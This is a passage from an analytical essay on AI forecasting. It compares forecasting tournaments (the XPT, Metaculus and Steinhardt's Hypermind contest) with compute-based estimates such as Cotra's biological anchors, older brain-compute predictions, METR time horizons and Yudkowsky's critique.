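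The forecast may already have been too low when the tournament closed. OpenAI had probably finished most of GPT-4's training by then, and the question counted unreleased models. Cotra had allowed for secret models in her forecast, but Hadshar found no sign that the XPT participants had considered them. One participant wrote in a comment under Jacob Steinhardt's 2023 review of the contests that he had stayed out of a benchmark question because he had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did.

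According to Hadshar, participants' reasons for expecting low spending were that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for some years, that large companies were cutting costs, and that a shortage of text would keep language models small. Some thought status had driven recent spending. Most low forecasts applied a modest multiplier to the current cost, while the higher ones started from what a company could afford or what earlier mega-projects had cost. Cotra had used the second approach.

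Discussion does not seem to have improved the forecasts. Readers commenting on a 2023 post from Planned Obsolescence, a blog by Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper, looked up the tournament's charts. The experts' spending forecasts started far above the superforecasters' and came down after the two groups talked, while the superforecasters' rose only a little. Both groups ended with a median of $100–180 million for the largest run of 2030. One commenter suspected groupthink among superforecasters. The experts may equally have deferred to people with better track records, which is sensible on most questions but made their forecasts less accurate on this one.

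### Scores that the tournament's forecasters thought unlikely

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI ability. The measures include MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level; QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts; and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard that AI systems reached in July 2025.

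| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average of the four | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Much the same advances in language models lay behind all four misses, so anybody who missed those advances was likely to miss in the same direction on every row. The misses are therefore not four independent pieces of evidence. Still, the superforecasters gave the experts' view fair consideration for months and ended up putting less than half as much probability on what happened as the experts did.

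The institute found that both groups overestimated progress on climate technology, so the participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the outcome was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, which makes it harder to blame a lack of general skill for the superforecasters' less accurate forecasts on AI.

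### The tournament's inputs in Cotra's model

Hadshar re-ran Cotra's model with the superforecasters' inputs to estimate the probability that someone can afford the compute for transformative AI by each date. The aggressive and conservative columns use the ends of the superforecasters' 90% ranges.

| | Cotra | Superforecasters, median | Most aggressive | Most conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 8% | 3% | 6% | 1% |
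| By 2050 | 46% | 20% | 32% | 7% |
| By 2100 | 78% | 60% | 71% | 31% |
| Implied median date | 2050 | About 2090 | About 2065 | After 2100 |

The biggest difference is in spending. In the model, spending doubles every 8.4 years and reaches about $120 million for the largest run of 2040, while Cotra projected $100 billion. The gap is 2.9 orders of magnitude, more than any plausible difference in hardware prices could offset.

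The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about only one input, algorithmic progress. Their answers implied that the compute needed for a fixed score on ImageNet would halve every 1.6 years, compared with her 2 to 3.5. To check whether this mattered, Hadshar multiplied the 1.6 years by 1.7, roughly the adjustment Cotra had made to her own data, and the results hardly changed. Hernandez and Brown had already measured a shorter halving time, 16 months, on the same task.

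Hadshar derived the 8.4-year doubling time for spending from the superforecasters' medians for 2024 and 2050, which puts their 2050 median at about $300 million. Grok 3 probably cost between $450 million and $900 million in 2025. If so, spending passed the 2050 forecast 25 years early. At 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, however, Grok 3's training run would have cost only about $140 million, which is below that forecast. The most aggressive version, which gives a date of about 2065, assumes that spending starts at $70 million and doubles every 6.7 years. Its projected spending is also already too low.

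That is good reason to disregard 2090, but it doesn't confirm 2050, which depends on thresholds that no tournament question covered. Hadshar also doubted that the participants would have accepted Cotra's model.

### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of questions on AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts into one. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. He looked at where each true value fell within the predicted distribution. If forecasts are unbiased, true values should fall evenly across its percentiles.

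The forecasters' errors cancelled out across all the questions, but when Prieto sorted the questions by type, he found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated compute and the number of research papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though by too little to rule out chance. These results fit the idea that AI improves quickly on well-defined tests while money and attention lag behind, but Prieto had doubts about that interpretation.

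His main doubt is about what the compute questions measured. Only two of the ten asked about the largest training run. Six were about the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest machines on it have no GPUs. The other two asked how much graphics performance a dollar would buy. They produced the largest misses, and the median forecast for January 2022 was almost three times the outcome. These misses came from a shortage that sharply raised GPU prices during the pandemic, so they are poor evidence about how much compute AI developers used.

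The forecasters were much closer on the questions about training runs. Their median for February 2023 was about 57,000 petaFLOPS-days, or 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the question resolved at 31,700, or 2.7 × 10²⁴, an error of −0.3 OOM. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 by then but released it a month after the date in the question. Counting GPT-4 changes the error to +0.6 OOM, which means the forecasters underestimated compute. Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used* lists the record for a later date as 321,000, ten times the February 2023 figure. The forecasters seem to have expected about as much compute as was publicly known, and much less than had actually been used.

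Metaculus forecasters made a different mistake on benchmarks. As months passed without a new record, they moved their forecasts towards the existing one, and then somebody published a better result after the question had closed. On COCO, a standard test of finding objects in photographs, the median forecast for January 2022 was 58.9 and the best score was 63.3. The jump was in line with the trend of earlier years. Forecasters didn't need a view about compute to answer these questions, and the image models that set such records used far less of it than the largest language models. The questions are therefore weak evidence of how well people predict benchmark scores from compute.

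### Steinhardt's contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley whose group had created the MATH benchmark, ran a better test. In August 2021 he commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. He used Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy, and each question had a $5,000 prize pool. He scored the first year's forecasts in *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022).

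When the forecasts were made, the best model scored 6.9% on MATH. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, and Minerva reached 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the result was 68%. Both results were far into the tails of the predicted distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on recognising actions in video, and somewhat slower on the fourth benchmark, which measures how well image classifiers resist deliberately misleading pictures.

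Google published Minerva on the day the questions resolved, and if it had published a day later, the resolved score for MATH would have been much lower. The timing affects the size of the measured error more than the conclusion that the forecasts were too low, because the same forecasters had predicted about 52% for June 2025, and Minerva nearly reached that three years early. By 2025 the best models scored above 97% on a 500-problem subset of the test.

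Hypermind's software limited how wide forecasters could make their distributions, which might have made them look more overconfident than they were. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who had published his predictions, thought that with wider tails the MMLU result might have fallen within his range, but he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, to forecast the 2026 MATH score using software without that limit. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

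Steinhardt himself had found the crowd's forecast of 52% on MATH for 2025 surprisingly high and said so at the time. He suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have predicted an even lower score. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

The contest also had two questions about compute, which Steinhardt left out of his scoring. Lifland was less confident than the crowd that compute would keep doubling about every 3.5 months, the rate reported in *AI and Compute*. This suggests that the crowd expected growth close to that rate, which is about 11-fold a year. The largest published training run grew only 8-fold in the two years from GPT-3 to PaLM. So the forecasters who badly underestimated MATH scores, if anything, expected too much compute.

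### Where the errors lay

The MATH forecast for 2022 is the clearest case of an error that came entirely from the step from compute to score. Even if the forecasters had known in 2021 exactly how large PaLM would be, they would have had no reason to raise their forecast of 12.7%. The line through the GPT-2 scores gives about 10% at that size, and PaLM itself scored 8.8%. The points the forecast missed came from training on mathematical text and from voting over many attempts, neither of which is part of a compute forecast.

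The XPT is harder to interpret because its participants underestimated both compute and benchmark scores. GPT-4 used about eight times as much compute as PaLM and scored 86.4% on MMLU less than five months after the tournament closed. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) attributed the gain mainly to scaling up, with no training aimed at the test. Someone who expected a $35 million run at the end of 2024 had no reason to expect such a model in early 2023, so the participants' underestimate of spending probably explains a good part of their error on MMLU.

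Compute explains less of the miss on MATH. By June 2023 the record was 69.6%, set by a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on step-by-step solutions. By Steinhardt's earlier estimate, a larger and better-trained model should have added about 6 points, a third of that year's gain. He thought much of the rest came from that extra training, which OpenAI had meant only to make the solutions easier to check. The Olympiad result depended even more on reasoning models, which nobody in the tournament had seen.

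Comparing the two XPT groups gives weak evidence for the same conclusion. On the inputs to Cotra's model, the experts' forecasts were closer to hers than the superforecasters' were by around an order of magnitude, and the domain experts also gave higher probabilities to the benchmark results. Expecting more compute may have led them to expect better scores, but AI researchers also follow new results more closely. Superforecasters' first-round forecasts for MATH in 2024 had a 95th percentile of 55%, barely above the score Minerva had just achieved, and Steinhardt thinks the experts may have done better simply because they heard of Minerva in time. Too few AI specialists answered the spending question to separate the two explanations.

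### Compute-based forecasts on the same questions

Cotra's compute-based forecast of spending was more accurate than the contestants', though she made it two years earlier. Her $1 billion for 2025 was at most 0.35 orders of magnitude too high on the H100 figures, while the superforecasters' median for 2024 was 0.5 to 0.8 orders of magnitude too low. She seems to have done better because she asked what companies could afford instead of what they had recently paid.

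There is no case of a compute-based projection beating crowd forecasts on benchmark scores. Hendrycks and colleagues made the only projection from model size for MATH, and it did worse than the crowd. Their line reached 40% at 10³⁵ parameters, while Steinhardt's forecasters expected more than 50% by 2025. Finnveden's curves cover different tests from those in the XPT and in Steinhardt's contest. Metaculus asked about SuperGLUE, which Finnveden also tracked, but its question was about the best score by any model, including models trained specifically for the test, while he projected scores for models that saw only a few examples.

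The closest comparison between the methods comes from forecasts of the 2023 MMLU score. In July 2022, Steinhardt published a forecast that added up likely sources of improvement, mainly larger models. Hypermind's median was then 72.5%, but he argued that combining the published techniques from Minerva and Chinchilla would be enough to reach 74.2%. The result fell at the 66th percentile of his forecast and far outside Hypermind's distribution. However, the Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did without publishing a compute model. He also forecast only two benchmarks, and on the other, MATH, Hypermind's forecasters did better.

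The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual XPT participants failed to beat an algorithm that continued the existing trend on each question. The group median was much more accurate but still did not clearly beat the algorithm. Many of the 38 questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such an algorithm, so the result provides little evidence about benchmarks alone. For a later contest that included benchmarks, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* lists respondents' failure to extend the existing trend among the main reasons they greatly underestimated scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. They reasoned instead from how hard the test seemed. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, the median forecast was 88% and the outcome was 81%, so forecasters' errors are no longer all underestimates.

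## Estimates of the compute needed for human-level AI

To predict from compute when human-level AI will arrive, forecasters need to estimate both how much compute it requires and how much developers will have. For half a century, they usually estimated the brain's memory or speed, projected when computers would match it, and expected human-level AI at about the same time.

### Computers as large or as fast as a brain

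In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with roughly 10⁹ bits of storage could play his imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling it from a person after five minutes of typed questioning. Estimates of the brain's storage at the time ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. Turing favoured the low end and thought that only a small part of the brain's storage was used for the higher kinds of thinking. He expected programming to be harder than building the machine, and calculated that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years could write the program.

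Computers reached the memory Turing specified, about 10⁹ bits, earlier than he predicted. The Cray-2 supercomputer had about 16 times that much in 1985, and by 2000 an ordinary desktop computer with 128 megabytes had slightly more than 10⁹ bits. The ability to pass as human in conversation took about a quarter of a century longer. In 2014 a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled 10 of 30 judges at an event in London, but the persona excused its bad English and the organisers ran no proper comparison. In 2024 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a controlled test in which participants talked for five minutes with a person or a program and then said which it was. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, real people 67%, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 22%.

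In 2025 Jones and Bergen used Turing's original arrangement, in which the interrogator talks to a person and a program at once and picks the human. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular kind of young person and 36% of the time without those instructions, so they were right in 27% and 64% of cases, both below Turing's 70%. Turing's predicted date was about 25 years too early. His storage figure was probably also too low. Meta's LLaMA 3.1, which passed the same test with a persona, has 405 billion parameters, or 6.5 × 10¹² bits at 16 bits each. This is 3.8 OOMs more than he allowed, though a smaller model might also pass.

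In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second and expected human-level machines by 2010. According to Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, computers reached the speed Moravec had projected for 2010 in 2008, but human-level ability did not follow. Moravec later raised his estimate to 10¹⁴ instructions a second, reasoning that matching the retina takes about 10⁹ and that the brain is about 100,000 times larger. He expected cheap machines of that speed in the 2020s and robots with humanlike intelligence by 2040. At the H100's price-performance, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s costs about $4,500, so the hardware has again arrived roughly on time, though an instruction is not quite the same unit as a FLOP.

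In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil estimated that matching the human brain would take 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, based on 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he thought 10¹⁶ would be enough. He predicted in 2001 that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second in about 2023. Today, $1,000 buys about 2.2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s of an H100's computing power, about 900 times too little. Supercomputers had reached 2 × 10¹⁶ by 2013, so his error was mainly about how soon that speed would become cheap.

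Ray Kurzweil expected a machine to pass a Turing test by 2029, and he has a public bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. Under its terms, each judge interviews each candidate for two hours, so results from five-minute tests don't settle the bet. Shane Legg has said that he formed his view after reading Kurzweil's 1999 book. Legg later published a probability distribution for the arrival of human-level AI, with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, and kept it unchanged for years.

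| Forecast | Brain or machine estimate | Hardware | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | 10⁹ bits by 2000 | Early | Forecast 2000, came about 2024–25 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ operations a second by 2010 | Slightly early | Forecast 2010, did not come |
| Moravec, 1999 | 10¹⁴ instructions a second, cheaply, in the 2020s | About on time | Forecast 2040, open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2005 | 10¹⁶ to 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second | Late at the price he named | Forecast 2029, open |
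| Legg, about 2000 | Largely Kurzweil's argument | | Mean 2028, open |

In both cases where the predicted date has passed, the hardware was available by then but AI still lacked the predicted ability. Kurzweil and Legg chose later dates, which are still two or three years away. If human-level AI arrives around then, they will deserve credit for the date but little for their reasoning, because they based it on the computing speed of a developed brain, while developers would have reached human-level AI by using vastly more compute for training.

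### The compute to run a brain and the compute to train one

Running a neural network takes far less compute than training it. Even if Moravec's 10¹³ FLOP/s had been enough to run a human-level program, somebody would still have had to produce that program. On Cotra's figures, a machine of that speed would need about 3,000 years to perform as many operations as a brain does between birth and age 32. Turing had seen part of this problem, since he suggested building a simple "child" machine and teaching it, but he did not estimate how much compute the teaching would take.

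Cotra also started from the speed of the brain, which Joe Carlsmith, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, had estimated at between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A central figure of 10¹⁵ corresponds to about 10¹⁵ synapses, each passing on roughly one signal a second, at about one FLOP per signal. Cotra multiplied this by ten because engineers' designs usually do worse than their natural counterparts. This gave 10¹⁶ FLOP for each "subjective second", the time in which a model takes in as much as a person does in a second. In 2020 a Japanese supercomputer could already perform 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. By the estimates in *Biological Anchors*, it could have run ten such models at once but would have needed 300,000 years for the version of training that needed the least compute.

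To estimate training compute from the compute needed to run a model, Cotra needed the model's parameter count. Networks of the time performed between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter per output. A model working at human speed would produce between 0.1 and 10 outputs a second, a range based on how often synapses fire, how fast people talk and how quickly they react. She settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which implies 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

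She also needed the length of a training trial, which she called the effective horizon. It is the amount of experience a model must go through before its developers can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. For a language model predicting the next word, that is about a second. For a model learning to run a company, it might be years. With a scaling law for the number of trials, the calculation simplifies roughly to this:

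training compute ≈ 10¹⁶ FLOP per second × H seconds × 10¹⁴ trials = H × 10³⁰ FLOP

Here H is the effective horizon. Cotra thought every value from one second to several years was plausible, and called H her biggest source of uncertainty.

### The six anchors

Cotra split the possible horizons into three bands, each covering three OOMs, and added three other ways of reading the biological evidence.

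| Anchor | What sets the threshold | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Operations in a brain from birth to 32, plus an allowance | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, trials of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-speed network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, trials of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
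| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, trials of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Operations in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that all six are too low. (Epoch AI's guide swaps the weights for short and long horizons, but Cotra's spreadsheet has them as shown here.)

The lifetime anchor starts from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s over 10⁹ seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP, which is only about ten times the compute used to train AlphaStar. Cotra raised this to 10²⁷ because current algorithms learn less efficiently than children do, and then to 10²⁸ because a lower figure implied a good chance that existing systems were already transformative. She also doubted the anchor because somebody would probably have trained such a system already if it were that cheap.

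The main question for the neural-network anchors was whether a transformative model must learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Cotra thought it must. The standard training method needs far more experience than a person does. AlphaStar, for example, played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft. She therefore expected that developers would have to train a model to be a good learner, and that each trial would have to last as long as it takes to learn a skill. Evolution also suggested long trials, because it selected human ancestors over generations of months or years.

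She worked an example with a model that could pick up a new video game as fast as a person. With trials of one hour and a model somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain, she calculated:

3,600 seconds × 10¹¹ FLOP per second × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 trials ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, training the game-player would have cost $200 million, so she was not surprised that nobody had done it. She used the same example against the genome anchor. Mice and people have genomes of about the same size, 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes. If a model needed only that many parameters, training the game-player would have cost about $2 million, so she took its absence as evidence that the anchor was wrong. She also thought that researchers could not quickly design a network in which each parameter does millions of operations a second, as a gene in effect does.

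She calculated the evolution anchor by multiplying 10¹⁶ seconds of animal life by about 10²⁰ animals alive at any time and 10⁵ FLOP/s per animal. The FLOP/s figure is for a nematode, a tiny worm, because nematodes are so numerous that other animals hardly affect the total. She meant the result as an extreme case in which researchers understand so little that they have to repeat evolution's search.

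### How the anchors become a date

The probability that somebody can afford transformative AI by year t is a weighted sum:

P(t) = w₁P₁(t) + w₂P₂(t) + … + w₆P₆(t)

Each w is an anchor's weight, and each P(t) is the chance that the compute that anchor requires is affordable by time t, given Cotra's assumptions about spending, prices and algorithms. Each anchor is a wide distribution, so it adds to the total both before and after its median becomes affordable.

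Epoch AI gives the combined probability as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The model's median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had. To test how much the result depended on her choices, Alexander moved weight towards the lifetime and evolution anchors, lowered her spending cap tenfold and changed the growth rates, but the median moved only to about 2065. He found it both reassuring and suspicious that forecasters on Metaculus and surveyed AI researchers had also arrived at dates near the middle of the century.

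### Cotra's move to 2040

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI to 2040 and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%. That roughly triples the odds, which implies she treated what she had learned in two years as about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it does not.

Her most important reason was that she had lowered the threshold. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, because that would speed up AI development and soon lead to models that could do the rest. If automation made AI research ten times faster, ten years of work toward an AI scientist would take one year. A model that automates one field can be smaller than a model that automates all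 fields. Programming also has plenty of training data, and most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the code, whereas most of the thinking behind a biology experiment doesn't appear in the published paper.

That removed her main argument for long horizons. She had seen little sign that developers could train efficient learners with less compute than she had supposed, but she no longer thought the first transformative models would need to be efficient learners. They could learn programming slowly, from huge amounts of code. She gave significant weight to a new anchor, a language model scaled up to roughly brain size, with trials lasting about a second.

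She also noted that money and early AI tools would speed up research, that deep learning had kept improving with scale when it might have stopped, and that benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters expected. Her correction to the price of compute also pointed to an earlier date. Companies had made less commercial use of language models than she expected, which pointed to a later date.

Much of Cotra's move from 2050 to 2040 came from deciding that developers could reach transformative AI by first building AI that does an easier task than she had assumed, so the move is a poor measure of how wrong she thought her original inputs were. Her definition of transformative AI stayed the same.

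Readers objected to the shape of Cotra's new forecast. It implied a 3.75% chance each year from 2036 to 2040 and only 1% a year in the decade after, a steep fall given that she was unsure when the spending boom would end. Cotra replied that spending was rising quickly from a low base and could not keep doing so, which meant the chance per year should be high during the boom and lower afterwards. Her reply is a good reason to expect a fall, but it doesn't justify timing the fall so precisely.

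### Which anchors training runs have passed

The thresholds are in FLOP with 2020 algorithms, so they should be compared with effective compute. If the largest run of 2026 uses 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, as the fourfold annual trend implies, six years of algorithmic progress at 2.8 times a year would make it equivalent to about 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP. At 6 times a year, the benchmark-based estimate, it would be equivalent to about 7 × 10³¹. The table shows how many OOMs each figure is above or below the anchors' medians.

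| Anchor | Algorithms improve 2.8 times a year | Algorithms improve 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | +1.9 | +3.9 |
| Short horizon | −1.1 | +0.9 |
| Genome | −3.6 | −1.6 |
| Medium horizon | −4.6 | −2.6 |
| Long horizon | −8.1 | −6.1 |
| Evolution | −11.1 | −9.1 |

Training runs have passed the lifetime anchor's median at either rate. Even without counting algorithmic progress, a run of that size is above 10²⁷, Cotra's original median before she raised it. If the anchor were right, developers would more likely than not have been able to build a transformative model by now. The economy is not growing at ten times its old rate, roughly her definition of transformative, so the anchor deserves less than half the weight she gave it. That weight was only 5%, so reducing it by a few percentage points changes her overall forecast very little.

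Cotra's original distribution gave the short-horizon anchor a weight of 20%. If the faster estimate of algorithmic progress is right, developers have already passed the anchor's median. If the slower one is right, effective compute is growing about elevenfold a year and should reach 10³¹ FLOP in about 2027. In either case, the next few years will test the anchor much harder than the last six have. If they pass without a transformative model, that 20% of the distribution will start to look too early.

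The medium-horizon anchor, on which Cotra's median mostly rests, is still out of reach by a factor of 400 to 40,000. No outcome up to 2026 tests it directly. Evidence that her growth rates were too low does not show whether 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP was a good estimate.

### What time horizons show about trial length

METR's measurements seem to bear on the horizon question, and Alexander applied them to it in Astral Codex Ten in February 2026. By then, models could do most tasks that take people seconds and were working through those that take hours, so he considered the seconds anchor ruled out. He also thought AI was unlikely to need horizons of years, because people can usually divide long projects among workers who each stay for less than a year. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* had included a guess that AI would need horizons of a few weeks to a few months to start seriously improving itself.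 If that guess is right, he wrote, all three of Cotra's horizons were off by at least an order of magnitude.

Models have improved since. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives GPT-4 a time horizon of 3.5 minutes at a 50% success rate, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at least 16 hours at the same rate. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

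But Alexander's comparison mixes up two quantities. METR measures how long a task a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon is how long each trial has to be during training. Under the short-horizon anchor, a model trained on short trials can go on to do long tasks, so a model's failure at long tasks today does not rule out that anchor, and success counts in its favour. If trials had to be as long as the tasks, a requirement of one month, or 2.6 × 10⁶ seconds, would put the threshold at about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, nearly two orders of magnitude above Cotra's medium anchor. That would make her forecast later, which is the opposite of what Alexander was trying to explain.

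Cotra gave three reasons in 2020 to expect such a transfer. First, OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat strong players in games of about 20 minutes with an effective horizon of only about two minutes, because its quick tactical play made up for mediocre strategy. Second, developers could reward a model for steps that people judged good, without waiting years for the result. Third, a model could learn short steps of reasoning and then string them together, which is close to how reasoning models work.

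She also calculated the average trial length for a mix of short and long trials. Suppose a fraction q of the training data goes to one-second skills, the same fraction of what is left goes to skills that take ten times as long, and so on up to 32 years. The average trial then lasts about 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. Nobody knew the value of q, and the compute estimates for these two values differ by five orders of magnitude.

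Pretraining, with trials of about a second, used most of the training compute until recently, and after some reinforcement learning the resulting models can do hours of work. This points towards Cotra's high values of q, but it doesn't settle the question, since developers publish little about how long their reinforcement-learning trials now are. They could also have run longer trials, because effective compute grew about 1,400-fold at trend rates in the three years between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview, while the time horizon METR measures grew about 270-fold. METR's tasks are also mostly software work with clear success conditions, where quick feedback is easiest to get.

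On balance, the evidence favours the lower half of Cotra's range of horizons. She revised her view in the same direction in 2022, before nearly all of this evidence was available.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety research, published a long fictional dialogue attacking the method. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because people know that brains and chips use energy in different ways. He argued that brains and AI systems also use computation in different ways, and that forecasters take the comparison of computation seriously only because they know less about it.

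Yudkowsky applied this argument to Moravec, who predicted the hardware date almost correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from it, and then to Cotra. Adding a training phase fixes Moravec's mistake, but the next forecaster might find another omission just as large. Yudkowsky also expected developers to reach human-level AI by a method that nobody in 2021 knew how to use, and he thought a steady halving time for the compute that algorithms need couldn't represent that. If it could, researchers should have been able to match the best systems of 2021 with the methods of 2006 and about fifty times as much compute, which nobody believed they could do.

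Karnofsky, then the head of Open Philanthropy, replied that he would take an analysis based on power seriously if AI performance rose reliably with power use, if power use were just reaching the brain's level, and if machines were beginning to see and understand speech at about the same time. Compute met those conditions. Carl Shulman, a researcher with ties to both sides, argued that researchers generally find new methods once they have enough compute to experiment with. Others added that each method works well only over a limited range of compute, so a new method mostly lets performance keep rising after the old one would have stalled. Tests on chess programs fit this view. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about one-fiftieth of the winner's compute, but no amount of extra compute would bring the 1995 software up to the 2015 level.

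The record since 2021 supports these replies' claim that compute is a driver of progress. The replies give much less support for using the brain to set thresholds. Even if more compute makes AI better at a predictable rate, that is no reason to expect AI to become transformative at 10²⁸, 10³¹ or 10³⁴ FLOP. This part of Yudkowsky's objection still stands. The only reply to it relied on Paul Christiano's short list of comparisons between natural and artificial devices. Nature is usually ahead by a few OOMs in that list, but the gaps range over five OOMs and change as technology improves.

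In December 2025, Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* accused Open Philanthropy of basing its funding on timelines that were too long. One commenter defended biological anchors as the least bad way to predict AI timelines, but conceded that a constant gap between nature and engineering was hard to believe without a mechanism. He would trust it more if somebody defined the measures in advance, added many more devices, and checked whether the same gap held in 1950 and in 2000. As far as the exchange shows, nobody has done this, though it would not take much work.

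The Chinchilla result illustrates a problem with the thresholds that Cotra based on brain size. It lowered the compute needed for a given test score but raised those thresholds, and a finding that reduces the compute needed for AI should not delay its predicted arrival. Some of Cotra's readers suggested that evolution had been short of data, not brain cells, because an animal can only gather experience for one lifetime. If so, an efficient artificial model could be much smaller than a brain, and the thresholds would be too high.

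Yudkowsky's alternative fared less well. He declined to publish a probability distribution, though he suggested that his median fell well before 2050 and offered even odds on 2030 in a half-serious bet. Alexander concluded in 2026 that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky predicted had appeared, and that Yudkowsky was right about the direction for a different reason, which was that existing methods succeeded sooner. That seems fair if reasoning models count as an extension of existing methods, which people still dispute. Because Yudkowsky committed to no compute threshold or date, his view can't be scored in orders of magnitude or in years.

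He made a weaker argument from a rule attributed to Charles Platt, that forecasters always put human-level AI about thirty years away. Moravec had said 22 years, and Cotra said 32. Alexander, checking the rule, also counted Kurzweil at 22, but the 2023 date he used was Kurzweil's estimate for when $1,000 would buy the computing power of a brain. Matthew Barnett, a forecaster, fitted a line to a large set of predictions, and it matched the rule only after he left out every date after 2100, which he admitted was arbitrary. Even then the median forecast was 25 years out. This support for the rule is too weak to justify rejecting a particular calculation.

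### Whether the extreme anchors cancel

Alexander answered objections to the anchors involving nematodes and genomes in Astral Codex Ten by arguing that the extremes offset each other. He wrote that a forecaster who keeps only the medium-horizon anchor gets almost the same estimates.

Cotra's weights are enough to explain this, without good method or luck. The anchors below the medium one (lifetime, short and genome) add up to 35%. Those above it (long and evolution) add up to 25%, or 35% with the 10% for "none of these". Because the two sides have equal weight, the median has to fall near the middle of the medium anchor. It would have stayed there even if the evolution anchor had been ten thousand times larger.

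In 2026, critics of Alexander's essay argued more generally that errors cancelling out does not validate a forecast. Averaging helps when several methods measure the same thing with independent errors, as when two studies estimate the effect of the same medicine. The six anchors are rival accounts of how AI might come about, and at most one of them can be right. If a process produces several implausible hypotheses, that is a reason to doubt the middle one too. David Roodman had already made the report's "ecumenical" approach his main criticism when he reviewed a draft for Open Philanthropy in April 2020, according to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*.

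The critics are right about this, and the medium anchor is weaker than Alexander suggests. Cotra described the division into three bands as somewhat arbitrary. The bands split nine orders of magnitude, from one second to 32 years, into equal parts, so the middle of the medium band, 8.8 hours, is the midpoint of a range chosen to include almost everything. She had no separate evidence that a trial should last about a working day. Removing the extremes therefore leaves the centre of her uncertainty, which is reasonable to use when nothing better is available but is not evidence that the medium anchor is correct.

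Cotra's assumptions made only about 10²⁸ FLOP of training compute affordable by 2030, which would have been several orders of magnitude short of the medium-horizon anchor even after algorithmic progress. Nearly all of the 8% probability she gave to transformative AI by that year must therefore come from the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. Leaving them out would have kept her median at about 2050 but removed the warning that transformative AI could arrive much sooner.

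## Predictions of economically useful AI

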